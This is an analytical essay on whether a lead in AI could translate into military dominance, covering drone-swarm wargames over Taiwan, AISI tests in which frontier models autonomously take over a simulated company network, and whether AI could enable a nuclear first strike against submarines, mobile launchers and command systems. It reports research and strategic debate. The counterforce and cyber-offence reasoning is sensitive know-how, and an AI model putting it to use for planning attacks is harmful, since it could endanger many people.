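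A country that trails in AI models could still lead in a particular kind of weapon, and drone swarms are the clearest example. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has discussed since at least 2020 how one command post could use AI to coordinate dozens of drones. In 2021 it identified swarms as a field where it might overtake the United States, although its drones were generally inferior, according to *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a report from the Institute for the Study of War in Washington.

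The PLA also lacks the data from two decades of combat operations that Hegseth listed among America's advantages. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. Simulation is a partial substitute. In September 2026 the Chinese start-up BladeAI published an AI simulation of a 48-hour air and naval campaign against Taiwan. The company had been advertising the simulation's targeting module to a PLA academy, according to Antena 3's *China a folosit inteligența artificială pentru a simula invadarea Taiwanului*. The software recommends hitting an early-warning radar first, then Patriot missile batteries and two air bases. In the recommended option, China destroys 80 per cent of the batteries.

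But the simulation leaves out cyberattacks and American and Japanese forces, according to Okaz's *48 ساعة لحسم المعركة*. Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies thinks the narrow scope may be deliberate if the product is for training. Using the simulation to decide whether to invade would be dangerous, however good the AI, because it leaves out the main reason an invasion might fail.

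### Taiwan in war games

For *The First Battle of the Next War*, CSIS ran a war game of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. In most runs the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but they lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops. At a rate of 150 a year, replacing the aircraft could take years.

The US Air Force's war games are a closer test of what autonomy adds. The Air Force lost a 2018 game in the South China Sea in record time and lost again over Taiwan in 2019, according to Defense News' *A US Air Force war game shows what the service needs* (2021). For the 2020 game it changed its mix of forces, including by adding a swarm of small autonomous drones. It defeated the invasion, but its losses were so heavy that later reports called the victory "pyrrhic".

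Ochmanek, whose team at RAND worked on the idea, describes a swarm of perhaps 1,000 drones flying ahead of the crewed aircraft, never more than ten kilometres apart, and passing data to one another. When one detects what looks like a destroyer, others gather to look from different angles. The crewed aircraft can then fire without switching on their own radars, which would give away their positions. Chinese air defence crews have to shoot at the drones or let the drones find them. Nobody could pilot hundreds of drones by remote control while China was attacking the satellites, so the scheme depends on AI. RAND examined eight classes of radio and concluded that the short links between drones would survive heavy jamming.

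The scheme also depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on a weapon. If shooting down a $200,000 drone takes a $1 million missile, the defender spends five dollars for every dollar the attacker spends. *Operating Low-Cost, Reusable Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Contested Environments* (Hamilton and Ochmanek, 2020) reported preliminary research finding that if the drones were cheap enough, an air force could replace them faster than the enemy shot them down, until the enemy ran out of missiles.

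Ochmanek himself recalled that some of the people judging an Air Force game doubted "all the magic" in the swarm. He also said that nobody had solved the problem of missile attacks on air bases. Because other forces changed between 2019 and 2020, it is impossible to tell from the victory how much the AI contributed.

A 2026 wargame by the Mitchell Institute, an airpower think tank, has the same difficulty. *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that about 60 participants fought a Chinese invasion set in 2035. One American team had the Air Force that current plans would produce. The other had fewer fighters, but more bombers, more autonomous drones and a new stealth fighter. The first team could not stop the invasion, but the second might have, partly because it could attack deep inside China. Both probably lost more aircraft on the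 ground, to missiles, than in the air, and neither could sustain a long war. The institute, which belongs to an association that campaigns for air power, recommended buying more aircraft.

Underwater drones did less well in a two-day game run in November 2025 by the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank. The American team's long-range, AI-controlled drones helped with surveillance, clearing mines and swarming ships in narrow passages, but were vulnerable in the shallow waters of the strait. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* calls them "useful contributors—not decisive". The organisers had to assume most of the drones' abilities, since nobody has used them in combat.

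One earlier RAND experiment did vary the AI directly. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues changed the rules of a commercial board game to include remotely controlled vehicles, fully autonomous ones, and vehicles whose crews had AI to help them follow the battle. But the battles were between companies, units of roughly a hundred soldiers, and were too small to indicate who would win a war over Taiwan.

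### Better weapons or more of them

A RAND report of January 2026 gives a way to estimate how much better a side's weapons must be to overcome an enemy's greater numbers. In its example, an air force has 300 autonomous jets that shoot down nine enemy aircraft for every jet lost when the numbers are equal, but it loses to an air force with 950 cheap drones. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* traces the calculation to a model from the First World War.

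The numbers fit the square law of Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer. If every aircraft can fire at any enemy, the larger force has two advantages. It fires more shots, and the enemy's shots are spread across more targets. Each force's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the *square* of its numbers:

- 300 jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- 950 drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win with about 300 left. The table shows how many drones would match the 300 jets if better AI improved the jets further.

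| Quality of each jet, relative to a drone | Drones needed to match 300 jets |
|---|---|
| 4 | 600 |
| 9 | 900 |
| 16 | 1,200 |
| 100 | 3,000 |

Doubling the quality of a force helps it only as much as making it about 41 per cent larger. A rival with more factories could match that fairly easily, and China installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots, according to The Cipher Brief's opinion essay. But if a lead made each weapon 100 times as good, the rival would need ten times as many weapons to match it, and the second premise would start to look plausible.

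The square law does not always apply. If the aircraft met in separate duels, quality and numbers would count equally, and the 300 jets would win easily, with a strength of 2,700 against 950. Combat may be more like separate duels if the drones can't find their targets or can't coordinate. Flying that many drones also takes AI, since 950 drones without it would need hundreds of pilots. So the trailing side needs AI good enough to fly a swarm, but not necessarily as good as the leader's.

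The RAND team also considered how AI would affect deception, command and cyberattacks. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) summarises the team's advice that the American military use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, local decision-making and resilience to cyberattacks. The advice to seek mass is hard for the United States to follow because it makes about 150 combat aircraft a year.

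### Cyberattacks

A better model gives a military advantage fastest in cyber operations, because the target is software. An attacker with access to a network can use the model almost at once, without building a weapon or retraining an army.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computer networks with a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model has to complete 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In a paper on the test, AISI reported that GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024, and that by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 with the same limited amount of computation.

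In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the company network, with a budget ten times as large. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took over the company network in 3 of 10.

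According to AISI, GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, got as far on the same network as an Anthropic model released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse. In a cyberattack, a model that is a few months behind can get stuck halfway where a newer one would take over the network.

These networks were easier to attack than a military one would be. AISI gave the models access at the start, there were no active defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. An attacker with a 30 per cent chance of success per attempt would have about a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If half of all attempts alerted defenders who then shut the attacker out for good, the overall chance of success would fall below 40 per cent, however many times the attacker was willing to try. AISI plans to add active defences to its tests.

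Defenders can use the same models. AISI staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for faults in a test copy of their research platform, and AISI reports that they found and fixed several real ones. A state that leads in cyber AI could therefore protect its networks better as well as attack more effectively. A trailing state could still disconnect its most important systems, though they would be less convenient to use.

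Even a successful cyberattack has to help military forces win a battle. About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems, including some that the Ukrainian military used. The attack was well timed, but Russia still failed to take Kyiv. A Chinese cyberattack that stopped Taiwan's radars for six hours would be very valuable if Chinese landing craft arrived during that time, but much less valuable if bad weather delayed them until the next day.

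### Inventors and adopters

Two theories about technology and power lead to different expectations for AI. In the first-mover theory, the country that invents a weapon has the advantage because it can use the weapon before anyone else has a copy or a defence. In the other, the advantage goes to whichever country adopts the invention best.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, defends a version of the adoption view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change the balance of power when they spread through a whole economy, which takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemical research, but the United States became the leading industrial power partly because it spread machine tools and standardised parts more widely. Ding's theory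 is about long-term economic strength, so it is little help in predicting the outcome of a ten-day battle for Taiwan.

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz of the University of Pennsylvania argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an army has to reorganise to use it. The harder it is to adopt, the longer the first country to learn to fight with it keeps its advantage. If AI models are easy to copy and armies are hard to reorganise, the lasting lead will be in military use rather than in the models themselves.

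Prussia's needle gun is a case in which the country that developed a new weapon won a war with it. The rifle, designed by the Prussian gunsmith Johann Nikolaus von Dreyse, loaded from the rear, so soldiers could reload lying down and fire several times as fast as an enemy with muzzle-loaders. In 1866 Prussia defeated Austria in seven weeks. At Königgrätz, the decisive battle, Austria and its allies lost more than 40,000 men, about half of them captured, while Prussia lost about 9,000. Prussia's lead lasted because Austria didn't copy the gun in time, even though Prussia had begun adopting it 25 years earlier and Austrian troops had seen it in action when they fought alongside the Prussians in 1864. In 1870 the French had a better rifle than the Prussians but lost to them. The Prussians had better artillery and a better general staff.

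Britain first used tanks in 1916, but *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that Germany soon overtook it by adopting them systematically. In May 1940 France and Britain had more tanks than Germany, and many French ones had thicker armour. Germany concentrated its tanks in armoured divisions, gave them radios and sent aircraft to support them, and France surrendered in six weeks. By 1945 Germany had lost the war to countries that built far more tanks and had learned to use them.

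Both cases suggest that adoption matters, but neither involves a technology that could help with its own adoption. A much better AI might write the software that connects sensors to weapons, design cheaper drones and rehearse new tactics in simulation, which is roughly what Hegseth wants from Open Arsenal and Ender's Foundry, his simulation project. That could reduce years of integration to months. It would do less to speed up building factories and training troops, so the side with better AI would need to start well before the war. A rival could see some of those preparations and would have time to build more drones of its own.

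## Whether an AI lead could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent

A country that lost a war over Taiwan would still have its nuclear weapons. The third premise of the strong claim is that those weapons would not protect it either. To defeat the United States, Russia or China completely, the AI leader would need *nuclear primacy*, the ability to destroy or block a rival's nuclear forces so fully that the rival cannot retaliate.

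In a March 2026 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways a state could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. It could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the command and communications systems that carry the order to launch. Or it could build missile defences that stop whatever the rival fires back. They think AI would help with all three, but probably not enough for a state to succeed.

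In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that whether nuclear deterrence survives an AI lead matters more than who builds the best AI. If deterrence holds, the winner of the race will not rule the world. A United States that came second could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could no longer police distant regions, because nobody would believe it would start a nuclear war over the South China Sea. If deterrence fails, the winner could demand tribute or annex whatever it liked.

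Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has confidently predicted that nuclear deterrence will fail. He claims that superintelligent AI could find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think he could be right, but they warn against assuming that AI can do anything, however difficult.

### The case from cheap engineering

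Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, makes a more modest argument in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), one that depends on neither superintelligence nor new physics. Pimpale lists six things an attacker must do. It must prevent *launch on warning*, in which the victim fires its missiles after detecting an attack but before any warhead lands. It must also find and destroy the victim's submarines, find and destroy its truck-mounted missiles, destroy every silo, and shoot down any missiles that survive. Finally, its leaders must overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

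Pimpale thinks the high cost of these tasks, rather than any physical impossibility, has protected deterrence. He expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. Most of the saving would come from design, testing, paperwork and management, so it would not depend on better robots. One of his examples is the star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing. It can cost over $100,000, although its camera, housing and electronics may cost only a few thousand.

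Pimpale's evidence from company accounts points to a saving smaller than tenfold. At Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two American launch companies, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI made all of that free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require manufacturing and launch costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Some of those costs might fall, since they include engineers' pay and overpriced components such as star trackers. Pimpale also expects larger savings in defence, where security clearances and regulations push up prices. But tenfold is closer to the upper end of what these figures suggest than to the middle.

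The saving matters because missile defence, like the drone swarms over Taiwan, depends on the cost-exchange ratio. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. Missile defence is hopeless at those prices, because a rival can add missiles for a tenth of what it costs to stop them. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the ratio would reverse, and the rival would run out of money first.

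But that example assumes a hundredfold saving. A tenfold saving would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's. The longer study behind the article, Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, does mention savings of "orders of magnitude", but the company accounts don't support savings that large.

With cheaper engineering, the leader could pay for several very large projects at once. Radar satellites would monitor the oceans and roads, underwater drones would follow submarines, and about 100,000 interceptors would orbit the Earth. Before launch, the interceptors would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each, but only $10 billion at $100,000 each, which either the United States or China could easily afford.

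### Submarines

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly listen for them, but modern submarines are very quiet and the sea is noisy. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

AI might help find submarines by combining faint evidence from many sources, including sonar, detectors that sense a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and radar satellites. Pimpale notes that a moving submarine sometimes leaves a surface wake that radar satellites can detect, and that satellites with lasers might detect even a stationary one down to 200 metres in clear weather. Neither method would track a submarine continuously, so his argument relies on underwater drones for that. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* also foresees AI coordinating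 swarms of uncrewed vessels to find and stalk missile submarines. According to Asia Times, a researcher named Stupples thinks such advances could make the oceans transparent in the mid-2030s, much as radar did for the skies.

In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Tom Stefanick, a submarine specialist associated with the Brookings Institution, explains why finding missile submarines is so difficult. He works through a search in which ten American attack submarines look for five Chinese or Russian missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres of sea. He assumes, in the Americans' favour, that they know which part of the sea each target is in, never mistake anything else for a submarine, detect every target that comes within ten kilometres, and face no interference.

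The Americans would need about 180 days to have a 95 per cent chance of finding each of the five submarines. Even then, the chance of having found all five would be only 77 per cent, and after 60 days it would be about 10 per cent. They could find all five in 63 days if the submarines stayed still, but a moving submarine can enter water that the searchers have already covered, so the chance of finding it rises more and more slowly and never reaches 100 per cent. An invasion of Taiwan might succeed or fail within ten days, long before the search was likely to find all five.

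Better AI would help sonar detect submarines, but only up to a point. Suppose a sonar system classifies sound as submarine or noise a million times an hour. If one in every 100,000 classifications is a false alarm, it will produce 240 false alarms a day while searching for five submarines. Making the system less sensitive reduces false alarms but causes it to miss more submarines. Stefanick points out that too many false alarms can make a tracking program lose its target even with unlimited computing power.

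An attacker could avoid the search by following each submarine from port. American submarines did this to Soviet ones in the Cold War, and a former commander of the Pacific Fleet recalled knowing exactly where the Soviet submarines were. Those submarines were noisier than Russia's newer ones, which may be nearly as quiet as American ones, and they had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Russia and China also keep their missile submarines in seas close to home, where they can use ships, aircraft, mines and seabed sensors against any submarine that follows. A missile submarine can deliberately lead its pursuer past those sensors.

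Trailing submarines would take a very large number of drones. A drone has less endurance than a nuclear submarine, so it would have to hand over the pursuit to another drone nearby without the target hearing. Stefanick assumes that drones could signal over ten kilometres, which he considers generous. Covering 10 million square kilometres of open ocean at that spacing would take about 100,000 drones, plus many more in transit or under repair. If they could signal over only five kilometres, it would take 400,000.

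The cheap engineering Pimpale describes would help most here. At an illustrative price of $1 million each, 100,000 drones would cost $100 billion. If AI cut the price to $100,000 each, they would cost $10 billion. But cheaper drones would not make signals travel further or more quietly underwater, and a rival would notice a fleet of 100,000 drones.

The rival could also use AI to hide. A loudspeaker playing a recording of a submarine is already a workable decoy, and generative AI could produce more convincing sounds. City St George's, University of London, expects navies to use decoy drones and to operate their submarines deeper and more slowly. Stefanick thinks the defender will usually gain more from new technology, because installing sensors, maintaining them and collecting data to train AI are all easier near home. He expects the missile submarines of all three countries to remain reliable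 for at least 20 years.

More recent research supports him. Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only one combination, AI applied to listening sonar, improves detection, and only gradually. Asia Times reports that Chinese articles claim a detection system that would leave an enemy submarine only a 5 per cent chance of survival. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reply that this would require many connected layers of sensors and presumably a lot of data on how the target sounds. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) also found that warming water is reducing the range of underwater listening in most of the areas studied.

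The United States has fourteen ballistic missile submarines, according to the Hoover Institution, and they patrol an area about ten times as large as the Chinese or Russian one. It therefore has the least reason to fear losing them. If Bessent imagines that a Chinese lead in AI would leave America defenceless, the loss of these submarines is the hardest part of that scenario to believe. An American lead that threatens China's submarines is less far-fetched.

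### Missiles on trucks and in silos

Russia and China also put long-range missiles on large trucks, which can hide under bridges and in tunnels. The United States has no such trucks, partly because Americans would object to nuclear weapons on their roads. AI is much better suited to finding trucks in satellite images than to finding submarines, because the United States probably already has more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training the AI.

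Even after an attacker finds a mobile launcher, the launcher can move before a missile arrives. If it drives at 40 kilometres an hour and was last seen 15 minutes ago, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometres, an area of about 314 square kilometres. A warhead that wrecks any launcher within 3 kilometres covers about 28 square kilometres, so the attacker would need at least 12 warheads to cover the area. At 60 kilometres an hour, the area more than doubles and the attacker would need at least 25. Knowing where the roads are would reduce both numbers, and live tracking would reduce them much further.

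In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani cites a paper by Thomas MacDonald, a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, on how a state could protect its truck-mounted launchers. The state could cover stretches of road with netting, or build decoys that look and move like launchers. An attacker facing 100 launchers and 400 convincing decoys would have to track and hit 500 vehicles. In a crisis, the state could also shoot down satellites and move the launchers through the gaps in coverage, though this would be very provocative. Only the last of these measures needs advanced technology, so a state well behind in AI could still use the others.

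Pimpale's answer is to attack in peacetime, when Russia and China usually keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and many of their submarines in port. An attacker would know exactly where to aim at these and would have to find only the few submarines at sea. But this works only if the rival suspects nothing. A rival that saw the satellites and interceptors going up could send out its launchers and submarines for as long as the danger lasted.

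Silos can't move, so their survival depends on whether an attacker can hit them hard enough. Keir Lieber of Georgetown University and Daryl Press of Dartmouth College argued in 2017 that modern missiles are much more accurate than those of the Cold War. A more accurate missile can destroy a silo with a smaller explosion. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of its energy, so a missile that lands ten times closer needs about a thousandth of the explosive power. Drawing on their work, Pimpale estimates that a strike with smaller, more accurate weapons might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. He thinks the lower death toll could weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

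Lieber and Press warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and they repeated the warning in 2023, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. A secret American government study found in 1983 that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. No American government has acted on these estimates. Even accurate missiles must hit the silos before the other side launches, and they can't destroy submarines that haven't been found.

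### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defence makes the other parts of the plan less demanding, because a first strike no longer has to destroy everything. Pimpale considers it essential, but at present it is far too weak. The United States has 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles, and he gives each a 55 per cent chance of hitting. A 99 per cent chance of stopping one missile would therefore require six interceptors, and the whole stock would be enough for seven missiles.

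Decoys make interception harder because space has no air to slow a light balloon, so it travels alongside the warhead and the defender may be unable to tell them apart. Suppose each missile releases one warhead and nine decoys, and the defender fires six interceptors at each object. The table shows what the defender would spend to stop one such missile, which costs its owner $1 million by Pimpale's figure.

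| Price of one interceptor | Cost to stop a missile without decoys | Cost to stop a missile with nine decoys |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $60 million | $600 million |
| $1 million | $6 million | $60 million |
| $100,000 | $600,000 | $6 million |

Even if interceptors cost only $100,000 each, the defence loses if the decoys work. AI that could recognise the real warhead would help the defence as much as another tenfold cut in their cost. But it would need training data on real decoys, which rivals have strong reason to hide. Rivals could also corrupt that data by making their missile tests misleading.

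The strongest objection to this table is that a first strike would shift the cost comparison in the attacker's favour. If the strike destroyed 19 of every 20 missiles, the rival would have to build 20 for one to survive. Each survivor would then have cost the rival $20 million, compared with the $6 million the attacker would spend to stop it, although the attacker would also have to pay for the weapons that destroyed the other 19. The objection is stronger when more of the missiles are in places the attacker can hit, and it has little force for missiles on a hidden submarine.

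Winter-Levy mentions a proposed American missile defense system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's. Interceptors in orbit keep moving around the Earth, so at any moment only a small fraction are near enough to stop a launch.

Winter-Levy also recommends a paper by the physicist Laura Grego on missiles and missile defences. He thinks the side firing the missiles keeps large advantages. It can fire from unexpected directions, use manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, launch many at once or attack the defences. A state that could not get a missile through might still smuggle in a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, though outsiders disagree about how close it is to deployment.

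### Cutting off the order to launch

A rival's weapons are useless if nobody can order their use. The American system for nuclear command and communications has more than 150 parts, including satellites that detect the heat of a launch, radars, aircraft and bunkers. AI might help an attacker find mobile command posts or target satellites. It would not help much against a bunker 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct nuclear hit.

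Cyberattacks are the most uncertain part of this subject. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons are not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly, but the systems that carry launch orders might have weaknesses. Pimpale doubts that an attacker could take over a warning system completely, but thinks faults discovered by AI could still confuse or delay the people who depend on it.

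A short delay in responding to an attack could matter a great deal. A submarine close to the coast can fire a missile on a low path that covers 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, and Pimpale estimates that leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. Silos that depend on launch on warning could be destroyed by then. The defender's submarines at sea would survive and could fire hours or days later.

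Governments have also prepared for losing their leaders. Each British missile submarine carries a letter with the prime minister's instructions, which may be to retaliate. The commander opens it after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter. In most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and use rockets to transmit the launch order. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

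An attacker would also have to keep its malicious software inside the rival's best-protected network until the day of the strike. The rival could be using AI to search for such software, and if it found any, it might reasonably conclude that a nuclear attack was coming.

### How sure an attacker would have to be

Each of these tasks is difficult, and a first strike has to succeed at most of them together. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has the same independent chance of finding each one.

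| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 35% |
| 95% | about 60% |
| 99% | about 90% |
| 99.9% | about 99% |

If an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of finding each of a rival's ten submarines, far better than any navy could expect today, it would still have about a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one. It would also have to destroy the submarines it found. If it destroyed 95 per cent of those, its chance of eliminating all ten would fall from about 60 per cent to 36. Winter-Levy says one submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. A missile defence that stopped 90 per cent of them would let 20 through, and one that stopped 99 per cent would let two through.

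The table assumes that each search succeeds or fails independently, which is unlikely. A new sensor that works may find every submarine, but a good decoy may make it miss several at once. Complete success is therefore more likely than the table shows, but so is a very bad failure, and a government could not tell in advance which it would get.

The attacker could test a sensor on its own submarines and practise hitting empty silos, but it could not rehearse against all the rival's forces at once, because the rival might mistake the rehearsal for a real attack. A program to disable the rival's command network would have to train on a copy, which would be only as accurate as the attacker's intelligence about the network. Lalwani asks what a president would do on hearing that an AI system knew the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. To order a strike, the president would have to believe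 the claim and risk losing several cities if it was wrong.

There is a political dispute over whether an attacker would need to destroy nearly all of a rival's arsenal. Most academic specialists accept the reasoning behind mutual vulnerability, so they think that destroying nine-tenths of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would achieve nothing useful. American governments have long preferred *damage limitation*, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, so it is worth preparing to destroy as many enemy weapons as possible. Luisa Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, found it plausible that a leader would be more willing to face five missiles than 300.

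AI would make that choice more common even if it never made a splendid first strike possible. In a war that a government was already losing, or one that it expected to turn nuclear anyway, cutting the retaliation from 300 missiles to five might look attractive. It is much harder to imagine a government in peacetime accepting the loss of five cities to dominate a rival. A partial success would therefore make a desperate war more dangerous, but it would fall short of the strong claim, which requires that the country leading in AI be able to dictate terms.

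### If AI advanced faster than the countermeasures

All these countermeasures take time, and a sudden advance in AI might not allow any. Winter-Levy compares how fast a lead in AI turns into a military advantage with how fast the threatened state adapts. If the state adapts more slowly, the leader might be able to strike before it catches up. The state could fall behind because AI progress was compounding or because its government was slow.

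The physical projects would probably take long enough for a rival to respond. Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to achieve nuclear primacy after gaining a large enough AI lead. He also accepts that even infinitely capable AI would eventually have to wait for people to run experiments. A rival seven months behind would match the AI the leader started with more than a year before the two-year mark, and could use it to design decoys, hide launchers and make its own missiles more cheaply. The leader's AI would have improved again by then, and Pimpale expects the leader to counter each of these measures faster than the rival can invent new ones. But hiding a missile usually takes less ingenuity than finding one. His scenario is much more convincing with a lead of several years than with a lead of several months.

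A new AI model could suddenly reveal many of China's mobile launchers, without any new hardware, if it made far better use of the satellite pictures and intercepted signals that the United States already collects. China would see no construction and might not know that anything had changed. Submarines would be safer from this kind of surprise, because nobody has an ocean-wide sensor network to supply the data such a model would need.

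A government would still have to test the model, change its war plans and persuade its leaders. Winter-Levy expects this to take longer than the technical advance. He also cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that even extremely advanced AI may be unable to solve some of the search problems, but Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far himself. Lalwani thinks a very fast advance could change the answer, and that governments should prepare for one even if they consider it unlikely. The confident forecasts that submarines will stay safe for the next twenty years also call for caution, because they cover only technologies that people can already foresee.

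### Believing that the deterrent is at risk

A government could react dangerously to a rival's AI lead long before its own weapons were vulnerable. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states will take greater risks with AI in their nuclear forces if they lack confidence in their second strike. A state that trusts its submarines can keep slow, human procedures, but one that fears losing everything in ten minutes has a reason to automate its warning systems, let commanders in the field launch without orders, or build uncrewed nuclear weapons. He suggests that North Korea or even Pakistan may be more tempted to take these risks than the United States, and that Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers is consistent with this argument.

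Using AI for early warning of a nuclear attack is risky. Little data exists on real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train the system on simulated ones. Officers might also trust it too much. In 1983 a Soviet warning system, which did not use machine learning, reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. An officer who had learned to trust a usually excellent AI system might have believed the warning.

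Horowitz expects this excessive trust to be most common when a technology is new. People later tend to trust it too little, especially after accidents, and judge it accurately only with experience. The leading state could become overconfident too. If it believed AI had located all its rival's weapons, it might take more chances in a crisis.

Horowitz doesn't think any of this is inevitable. Armed forces want weapons that work and that they control, and AI that recognised a launch sooner could give a leader more time to think. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz is also discussing AI built for particular tasks, not the general systems that Aschenbrenner has in mind. He presents his argument as a prediction because there is so little evidence about how armed forces will use AI in nuclear systems. SIPRI's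 *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from a Swedish peace research institute, likewise warns that AI is adding uncertainty that could lead to unintended nuclear escalation.

Several measures that would preserve a deterrent also make accidents more likely. Trucks carrying nuclear missiles crash more often if they drive faster. If a government delegates the power to launch, more people can start a war by mistake. Goldstein and Salib imagine states building more systems like Perimeter, some of which might fire automatically unless somebody cancelled the launch at regular intervals. They also imagine a weak state threatening to wreck the world's climate by exploding a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile defence could prevent.

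The United States is already planning radar satellites, the first due for launch in 2028, and a missile defence system called Golden Dome. It has reasons for wanting both that are unrelated to a first strike, but China cannot verify them, and the same satellites and interceptors would help a later president who wanted to attack. China's military planners are likely to prepare for what the equipment could do, even if no American leader ever believes it would work well enough for a first strike.

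## What a state that falls behind would lose without a war

A country that falls behind in AI could lose a great deal even if it keeps all its nuclear weapons and stays out of war. In the mildest case, its spies learn less than its rival's and its networks are easier to break into. In the worst case, subjection, its government has to take orders from another on matters as basic as its borders or who holds office. The table lists six degrees of loss, with a rough judgement of the lead each requires.

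| What the trailing state loses | Lead its rival needs | How long the lead must last | Do nuclear weapons limit the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets and secure networks | A few months in frontier models | Weeks or months | Hardly at all |
| Conventional deterrence | Probably years, in fielded weapons | Until a war could be fought | At home, but less so for distant allies |
| Independence from foreign suppliers | Enough in models and computing power that no substitute will do | Years | No |
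| Influence over allies and rules | Models and chips that other countries badly want | Years | Very little |
| Freedom from coercion | The ability to do harm that the trailing state can't block or match | As long as the dispute | They limit what the leader can demand |
| Self-government | A decisive advantage | Long enough to disarm the rival | Yes, unless AI can cancel them |

In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models that could take over a simulated company network were a few months newer than models that got stuck partway. A leading state might keep that advantage for only half a year, but it would still have the plans it stole in that time. Nuclear weapons wouldn't deter the theft, because no government is going to threaten nuclear war over espionage.

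Conventional deterrence, or convincing a rival that an attack with ordinary forces would fail, takes longer to erode because the leader has to put better AI into working weapons and train people to use them. A rival a few months behind would be doing the same.

Europe is already losing some influence over AI rules. The European Union has written some of the world's most detailed AI law, but Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, argue that governing a technology is different from controlling the capabilities that make it powerful. The European Commission accepted in an action plan of 7 July that most frontier capabilities come from outside the EU and that opaque decisions often determine who can use them. An EU rule about a model matters less if the developer or its government can withhold the model from Europe.

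Subjection would require by far the largest lead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single improvement in AI would be enough. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels of capability, where a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one only slightly behind.

### The balance of power and the balance of resolve

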